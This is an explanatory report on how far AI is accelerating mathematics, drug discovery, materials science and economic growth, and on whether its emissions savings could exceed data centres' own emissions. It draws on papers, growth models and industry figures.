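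The most admired result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. The model proved that none lies beyond 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry about the centre line, that none lies before 1/8. This rules out a quarter of the strip, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a thin sliver that narrows towards nothing.

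This result is also unusually easy to trust. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistranslation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the argument. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a human who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. But OpenAI concedes that the proof did not come from its standard procedure, so we can't use the three-hour average to estimate the resources it took.

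Some later claims deserve more caution. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Proving existence is part of another Millennium problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University points out that the official problem description does not accept the weak kind of existence the model proved unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. He considers the theorem valid but the press release misleading.

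### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

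The Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran it through several independently written checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a wrong argument. They also confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay institute will consider paying the prize only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance of the proof.

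Alpöge spent about six weeks on the proof with Claude and chose the direction of the search. In his announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes combining two ideas from a simpler setting and steering Claude to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof is therefore better evidence of how far AI can take a fruitful approach than of whether it can choose one unaided.

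It does show how badly people can underestimate the speed of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, had told the Forecasting Research Institute that there was a 10% chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

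### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematical research doesn't require mice, crystals or volunteers, so it has almost none of the slow stages that limit a drug programme. More intelligence therefore speeds up nearly all the work of finding a proof. A developer can also run a model on thousands of problems at once, because they don't need to share a laboratory.

Easy checking also helps in training. When a model attempts a proof in Lean, a computer can check it immediately, so the developer can reinforce whatever led to success, millions of times over, without paying an expert to judge each attempt. Biology has no such immediate check, and it may take ten years to find out whether a drug proposed by a model works.

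Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. *Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Even so, both views give reason to expect fast progress in chip design or software, where tests are quick, but not much reason to expect it in fields where each test takes years.

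### Drugs in human trials

The best-documented drug from generative AI is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, used one AI system to pick a protein called TNIK as the target and another to design a molecule that blocks it.

Xu and colleagues (2025) published the results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, randomly assigned 71 people in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the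 highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

That is a promising difference for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines. But with groups this small, the plausible range for the high dose was about 11 to 186 millilitres, which overlapped with the range for placebo. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. A larger trial could confirm the benefit, or show that it is smaller or absent.

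Another drug, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, has gone further. Takeda announced in December 2025 that it had met its main goals in phase 3, the large trials that precede approval. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation of how molecules bind, combined with machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. Other candidates have failed. The AI drug company Recursion, for example, dropped REC-994 in 2025 when longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

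*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports success rates of 80–90% in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, the rate was about 40%, close to the historical average, and only ten drugs had reached that stage. One possible explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but is not yet better than people at choosing which biological targets they should act on. The sample is too small to establish this, and it only weakly supports the hope that AI will double a drug's overall chance of success.

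### Discovery and work at the bench

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and some of biology's most useful tools, including CRISPR, began as enzymes in bacteria. But a research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

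Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" covers anything from having the idea to analysing somebody else's data. The difference matters for forecasts. If Claude found the system on its own, the case suggests that AI can multiply discoveries. Completing four years of work by specialists would suggest only that AI can speed up the last stage of a discovery, which is useful but is much weaker evidence for a tenfold rate. The Navier–Stokes result led to a similar dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on the problem when OpenAI announced its solution. They allege that the company had access to their data and used their ideas, but OpenAI denies this.

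Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which a chatbot can describe but not perform. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. To test whether AI could help a novice do dangerous work with viruses, the researchers chose harmless tasks that need similar techniques. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

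So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the result was also compatible with no benefit or a small harm. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones might well do better. Still, these models already did well on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that such scores overstate how much a model helps in the lab.

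### New materials

In 2023 DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that predicts which crystals would be stable. Merchant and colleagues (2023) report 2.2 million candidate structures in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. They calculated that about 381,000 were stable, meaning that they should not break down into other known compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which shows that the method can find real materials, but not that those laboratories needed GNoME to find them.

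The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time. Many were minor variations on known substances, with one element swapped for a similar one, and others contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use. They also objected to the word "material", which to a chemist means a substance with some demonstrated function. By that standard, GNoME had produced a list of possible compounds whose uses were still unknown.

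Claims to have made the predicted materials were also disputed. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that mixes powders, heats them and analyses the product without human help. They reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had made nothing new. In many cases, the predicted crystal had each kind of atom in its own fixed place, but the real product was probably a known compound in which the atoms share those places at random. The two can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the automated analysis had not told them apart.

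The same difficulty came up in 2025 with MatterGen, Microsoft's system for generating materials with a requested property. Its developers asked for a certain stiffness, made one of the suggested compounds, and measured a value within 20% of the target, so the property prediction succeeded. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound was not new, because it was a disordered compound that other chemists had reported in 1972 and was already in MatterGen's training data.

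### Science as a whole

Individual successes do not show whether AI is speeding up research in general. For a time, the most quoted evidence that it does was *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT. The paper reported that, among 1,018 scientists at a large company, those with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. These figures seemed especially valuable because they measured products and patents, while most studies count only papers. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal, so the figures should not count as evidence in either direction.

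In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41 million natural science papers had used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged 22% less with one another's work.

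The gains for individuals probably overstate the effect of AI, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt it. A plausible explanation for the narrowing is that AI works best where there is already a lot of data, so researchers move toward those topics and away from others. A narrowing of 4.6% is small, and most of the papers predate today's language models. But it could do real harm if researchers keep concentrating on the same well-measured questions, since many of the best discoveries have come from obscure ones.

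Current agents might take on a wider range of questions if they could do research on their own. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested this using the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two case studies cannot establish a general limit, and stronger models have come out since. But the results are consistent with the Riemann proof, where the model did extraordinary technical work after an expert had told it where to look.

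### Where the bottlenecks are now

AI has made mathematical proofs less scarce than people who understand them. Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found in late September. OpenAI then released its own proof of the same conjecture, and Kogler posted his paper four hours later (Bañuelos, 2026, *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*). If two people needed ten days for each of the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's release, the whole release would take about 31 years of one person's working time.

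Computers are taking over part of the work of checking mathematical proofs. AxiomMath, a start-up, had AI agents translate some 7,654 pages of a standard reference work in algebra and geometry into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. Verifying a new result in those fields should now be much easier, because its author can build on definitions that the computer has already checked.

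A proof can be verified without being clearly explained. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so the paper would be explaining a different argument from the verified proof. Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand his own proof.

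How much this matters depends on what people want from mathematics. An engineer who relies on a theorem may only need to know that it is true, but mathematicians mostly value hard problems for the ideas that solving them produces. More than two dozen Fields medallists warned in an open letter that large numbers of solutions that people don't understand could harm the field. Tao compares the effect to a film spoiler, because people explore a problem differently once they know a solution exists. For the hopes about health and poverty, the more immediate limit is that few of these theorems have a use. Leech and colleagues, for example, rate the new zeta result as having no practical value.

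In medicine, clinical trials are still the bottleneck. Insilico says it went from a target to a candidate molecule for rentosertib in 18 months, which is fast. But the first human tests began in 2021, the phase 2a results appeared in 2025, and the larger trials are still to come.

Materials research needs more synthesis and careful analysis. Even if all 41 of the A-Lab's claimed successes are real, a laboratory working at that pace would need more than 400 years to make GNoME's 381,000 stable compounds. More robots would cut that time, but chemists would still have to confirm what each one had made and find a use for it. A better way to choose which few hundred compounds to try would probably help more than another million predictions.

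## How fast could AI make economies grow?

A discovery makes people richer when it lets them produce more with the same effort, or make something they could not make before. Economists measure these gains mainly by inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year. The abundance that Hassabis and Altman predict should therefore show up as faster growth in GDP per person. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts its growth in the United States at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, which doubles incomes every 35 years.

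Some researchers think AI could raise that rate more than tenfold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 30%. At that pace, the world economy would double in less than three years. At the other extreme, one well-known estimate has AI adding less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth over the next decade. Both camps use similar equations and disagree mostly about the inputs.

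### If machines could do all the work

A company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, and each further machine adds less. Whole economies have the same problem, because they can use their output to build more machines but not more workers. AI that could do any job would remove this limit. An economy could spend part of its output on chips and robots that do the work of extra people, and the larger output would pay for more chips and robots.

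Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out what happens once machines perform every task in the production of goods. Output then equals *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is how much each unit of machinery produces in a year. The stock grows at this rate:

growth rate of machinery = *s* × *A* − δ

Here *s* is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. Suppose they invest 20%, 5% wears out, and a dollar's worth of machinery produces 40 cents' worth of goods a year. The stock of machinery then grows by 3% a year, an ordinary rate. If better technology doubles *A*, growth rises to 11%, and if *A* doubles again, it rises to 27%. Each improvement raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in today's economies a better machine raises it only temporarily.

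If AI also does all the research, technology improves faster and faster. Suppose technology takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, so the equation gives an infinite income at a finite date. No physical economy could reach that, which suggests that something missing from the equation, such as energy or the time that experiments take, would become the bottleneck first. Aghion and colleagues discuss several such limits, including tasks that nobody manages to automate.

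Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate what an AI worker would cost. They use a rough figure of 10^15 calculations per second for the human brain, and find that hardware with this capacity cost about $15,000 in 2023. In their model, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

With 20% of output saved and invested, the limit is almost exactly $15,000, so the condition only just holds. If each AI worker also needed a robot body and cost $50,000 in total, people would have to save about 46% of output. But the calculation ignores further falls in hardware prices and all other technological progress, both of which would make fast growth easier.

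Erdil and Besiroglu also base their argument on the fact that ideas can be reused. A second factory needs its own machines but can use the same design as the first. Doubling all the machines in an automated economy should therefore double output, and doubling the research effort should raise it further. Their figures imply that doubling both would eventually raise output about 2.5-fold, even if ideas are getting harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate. They examine nine counterarguments, take regulation and scarce inputs such as land and energy most seriously, and put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

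Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the loop. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and some of that output goes back into AI. With its default settings, the simulated economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI itself calls "far too aggressive to be plausible". One reason for the high figure is that a benevolent planner with perfect foresight makes all the investment decisions, whereas real investors don't know how capable AI will become. Epoch AI also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, although many tasks would require robots. In a review of the model, the economist Ben Golub adds that it treats the way people and AI work together as fixed, though it is likely to change a great deal.

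### Cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that productivity hardly rises in some kinds of work. The standard example is a string quartet, which takes four players as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' wages have risen anyway, because musicians would otherwise leave for better-paid factory jobs. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. As productivity rises in farming and manufacturing, their products get cheaper and their share of GDP shrinks, while the share spent on slowly improving sectors grows. Growth then depends on what Aghion and colleagues describe as "essential and yet hard to improve".

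Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Amdahl's law follows the same logic, except that an economy can partly make up for a scarce input by using something else. The most important number in this dispute is how far it can make that substitution.

### Two times richer or thirty

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, producers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Below 1, the inputs mostly need each other, like bread and an oven. Above 1, they mostly compete, like trains and buses. Economists often put σ into a constant-elasticity production function. For two equally important groups of tasks, *X* and *Z*, it is:

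*Y* = (½ × *X*^ρ + ½ × *Z*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose *X*, *Z* and output *Y* all start at 1, and AI then makes the tasks in *X* 100 times more productive but leaves *Z* unchanged. The effect on output depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if half the tasks become 100 times more productive | Output if they become 10,000 times more productive |
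|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

Better AI hardly raises output in the top two rows, because the unchanged half of the tasks already limits it. The example is too pessimistic in assuming that everybody stays in their old job. If people could move freely from *X* to *Z*, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise 3.3-fold, though even infinitely productive machines could not raise it more than fourfold.

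Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They cite a review that supports this value and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7, but all of these estimates concern how easily capital replaces labour. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because the published estimates include cases where a firm hands a whole task over to a machine. They also point out that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, computers' share of income should have grown, but in American business it fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently.

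This is decent evidence about past computers, which calculated quickly but left most decisions to people, and weaker evidence about machines that can also make those decisions.

With an elasticity of substitution below 1, even very large productivity gains in one sector can have a small effect on total output. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. GDP would rise by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level at 0.75. The calculations hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so they leave out what displaced workers would produce in new jobs.

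### Do any tasks stay human?

A low elasticity slows growth only while some tasks remain slow. Epoch AI's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, well within the range where weak links matter. Growth in its simulated economy still takes off because machines eventually perform every task, and Epoch AI reports that this usually happens even with much stricter bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth if they let automation reach 100%.

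If people keep doing 5% of tasks forever, infinite productivity in the other 95% makes the economy in Jones and Tonetti's model only about 3.6 times as rich, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which they assume is 0.5% a year. Their candidates for such work include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a bad night. Robots might learn to do the wiring. Many parents might still want a person in the classroom even if a machine could do the job, but it is hard to say how much extra they would pay.

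In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950. Growth then reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the present trend. For the next 75 years, the economy follows almost the same path whether it is heading for full automation or some tasks stay human permanently, so it could take that long to tell which is happening. In a faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human.

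These dates are rough. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its estimate of how much work past technology had automated comes from asking ChatGPT, which it calls a "heroic measurement". The faster version also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the actual rate. Critics think even that version is too slow. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026), which cites a slightly higher figure of 13% for 2040, predicts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* takes its speeds from history, so it cannot settle whether AI will break with history. That depends on how soon AI and robots can do the tasks now left to people, and past economic data contain little information about this.

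Charles Jones points out that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because damage to one essential link, such as the financial system, can harm everything that depends on it.

### Forecasts for the next decade

Near-term forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are much lower than the simulations. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated the gain by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably take over by the average saving on each. By Jones and Tonetti's account, he found that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, or at most about 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over ten years.

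Acemoglu's figure is best treated as an early, low estimate. It relied on studies of chatbots and other tools from before AI agents could carry out long tasks, and it allowed for little growth in the range of tasks AI could do. His method is still useful because it requires anyone with a higher forecast to specify which tasks AI will take over and how much that will save. For example, saving 50% on tasks that make up 20% of the economy would cut total costs by 10%, which is a lot of money but far from explosive growth.

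RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a world in which AI only assists people and another in which it can replace them completely. Full replacement raised annual growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. An extra 3.8 points for ten years would make an economy about 45% larger than it would otherwise be. RAND presents its estimate as an upper bound that assumes safe and successful deployment, yet it is far below the 30% annual growth that Erdil and Besiroglu consider about as likely as not this century. Estimates vary widely with the choice of model, even when they all assume that machines can do all the work.

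Amodei's goal of 20% growth in developing countries partly involves catch-up growth, in which poorer countries adopt methods that richer ones already use.

### More code, fewer products

Software is the best place to test these ideas, because programmers adopted AI early and record nearly everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in a given week might have been using it privately.

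The AI coding tools increased the amount of code much more than the number of finished products. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by 30%.

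Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. Their estimates are consistent with an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. At that value, even unlimited code would lead to only a limited increase in finished software.

New apps became more common in four large app marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data cannot show which.

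Programmers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and their result for autocomplete is similar to that of an earlier experiment. They cite other studies of coding agents with conflicting results, including a randomised trial in which agents made experienced developers 19% slower and studies that found gains of 35–40%. They could not measure software quality directly, and they had no data on most of the software that companies write for their own use.

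Each generation of tools did increase finished output. Releases rose by about 10% with autocomplete alone and 30% with all three kinds of tools. Weak links therefore reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it, and the bottleneck could ease if AI learns to review code as well as it writes it.

### Can AI keep improving AI?

Explosive growth could start in the AI industry. If AI speeds up research on AI, the better AI could do still better research, and the resulting systems might then automate everything else. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this loop would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find further improvements, but those improvements get harder to find. The loop keeps accelerating on its own if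 a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%.

To apply this to real systems, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% since coding agents came out. The loop therefore has about three-fifths of the required strength, but it has been getting stronger.

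Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, call this calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is difficult partly because AI companies do not publish how much computing power their own research agents use. AI progress could continue even below the threshold, because companies keep adding computing power. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Higher revenue also pays for more chips, which creates a second feedback loop through the economy.

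Even a loop above the threshold could stall if one part of the work doesn't improve. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes, each taking half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would halve the total computing power needed, and progress would then stop until somebody improved the other.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result, without getting much better at running a hospital. Progress in AI would then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. The mathematical results of 2026 make this a realistic possibility.

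### What GDP misses

GDP measures production, which is only loosely connected to how well people live. Suppose a million patients each need treatment that costs $20,000 a year, and AI helps to find a pill that cures each of them for $100. A single payment of $100 million would replace annual spending of $20 billion. Patients and insurers would spend the savings on other things, so GDP might soon recover or even rise as cured people went back to work. But the main benefit, freedom from pain, isn't sold, so it would never appear in the accounts. Statisticians could record the pill as a huge fall in the price of treatment, which would raise inflation-adjusted GDP, but only if they counted the pill and the old treatment as versions of the same product.

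Cost disease makes this problem worse. The cheaper AI makes something, the less that thing tends to add to total growth, as happened with computers. GDP could therefore grow at an ordinary 3% a year while medicine improved faster than ever. Slow growth would be evidence against the predictions of explosive growth, but not necessarily against Amodei's hopes for health.

GDP can also rise without making most people better off. Suppose output doubles while the share that goes to workers falls from 60% to 25%. Total wages drop by about 17%, and the owners of machines receive more than the entire gain in output. Trammell and Korinek review economic models in which AI does essentially all work, and find that growth rises dramatically while labour's share of income falls. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources become.

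Weak links would protect workers from some of this. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks become so valuable that labour's share of income eventually approaches 100%. With full automation, the owners of capital eventually receive all the income. The fastest growth in these models therefore comes with the greatest need to spread ownership or redistribute income, since most people could no longer live on what they earn from work.

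## Would using AI cut emissions by more than it adds?

Faster economic growth usually takes more energy, and AI itself uses a lot of electricity. But existing AI tools can help power grids, buildings, factories and vehicles burn less fuel. By 2035, they could cut emissions by several times the amount produced by all the world's data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. However, the tools would have to be used far more widely than they are now, and people may use some of what they save to consume more.

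Most of the figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which analyses energy markets and policy for its member countries. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), burning fuel released about 35 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of carbon dioxide in 2024. Estimates that also include methane and other greenhouse gases are in GtCO2e, the gigatonnes of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

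### How AI saves fuel

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. If grid operators don't know how hard the wind will blow tomorrow, they keep gas plants running in reserve. When there is more wind power than the grid can take, they switch turbines off. Better forecasts reduce both kinds of waste. According to the IEA's follow-up report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), one AI model in Chile forecasts up to 15% more accurately than the previous industry standard, which lets the grid use more wind power.

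AI can also adjust electricity demand to match supply. One system manages more than 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries. By turning them down when electricity is scarce, it can cut demand by about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large power stations. This reduces emissions if grid operators would otherwise have started up a gas or coal plant.

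Oil and gas operations leak methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. AI can find these leaks sooner by searching satellite data, but emissions fall only when somebody repairs the leaks.

In buildings, factories and vehicles, AI mostly reduces waste. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts typical savings at around 10% of a building's energy from better control of heating and cooling, more than 2% in cement production from a better fuel mix, and 5–10% in transport from better routes and smoother driving. A Brazilian steel producer uses AI to predict the temperature inside a blast furnace, so its operators waste less fuel and material. Because these sectors are so large, even modest percentages could add up to large savings.

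### What data centres emit

The IEA estimates that data centres cause about 0.18 Gt of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. The estimate covers all the electricity they use, including for storing files and streaming video, but leaves out their backup generators and the manufacture of their chips.

Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, while global demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In centres built for AI, it rose by 50%. The IEA expects the total for all data centres to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. It projects that they will emit around 0.35 gigatonnes in 2035. If people adopt AI faster than expected, they could emit 0.5 gigatonnes that year, according to an article by IEA staff in RiEnergia.

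These projections are uncertain because two strong trends have opposite effects on AI's energy use. The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people increasingly use AI to make videos, reason through hard problems or work as an agent, and such tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

### An estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 gigatonnes

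In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) calculate that AI could reduce emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year by 2035. Nicholas Stern is a climate economist at the London School of Economics, and several of his co-authors work for the consultancy Systemiq. They look at power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together produce about half of global emissions.

They assume that people adopt a new technology along an S-curve. Sales start slowly, speed up once the product reaches the mass market, and level off when most customers have it. Three conditions determine how far along the curve a product gets:

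- Affordability is its cost compared with the alternatives.
- Attractiveness covers performance and convenience, or in the case of food, taste and texture.
- Accessibility is how easily people can get it and use it, which for an electric car includes finding a charger.

Stern and colleagues rate each condition on a five-colour scale from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2). They weight the ratings differently for each sector, combine them into a maturity score, and read the matching market share off a curve based on similar past technologies. They do this twice for 2035, with and without extra help from AI, and use the difference in market share to calculate the emissions that AI saves. In power and road transport, they also estimate how much AI improves the efficiency of the low-carbon technology itself.

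The result is sensitive to these ratings because of the curve's shape. On a typical S-curve, one improvement might raise a product's market share from 10% to 23%, and a second of the same size might raise it to 45%. For a product that has barely left the laboratory, the same improvement might add only one percentage point. Judging that AI will turn a condition from yellow to green can therefore change the estimated emissions cut by hundreds of millions of tonnes.

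| Sector | How AI helps | Saving in 2035 (GtCO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | More usable electricity from wind and solar | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Tastier and cheaper substitutes | 0.9–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | More car sharing and more electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from meat and dairy. Without AI, Stern and colleagues expect substitutes to have 8–14% of the market in 2035. In their ambitious scenario, AI finds proteins with better taste and texture, and the share rises to 18–33%. In their highly ambitious scenario, substitutes also cost no more than meat and dairy in every category, and the share reaches 27–50%. The 5.4 Gt total therefore requires substitutes to take half the world's meat and dairy market within about a decade, which is much more speculative than using AI to tune a boiler. Without this sector, the total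 is about 2.3 Gt.

The power estimate assumes that AI can raise the output of wind and solar plants, relative to their capacity, by up to 20%. Better forecasting can recover only electricity that the grid now wastes. If a grid wastes 5% of its wind power, ending all the waste raises usable output by about 5%. A grid would have to be wasting a sixth of its wind power to gain 20% this way. Some grids may waste that much at times, but elsewhere AI would have to get more power out of the turbines and panels.

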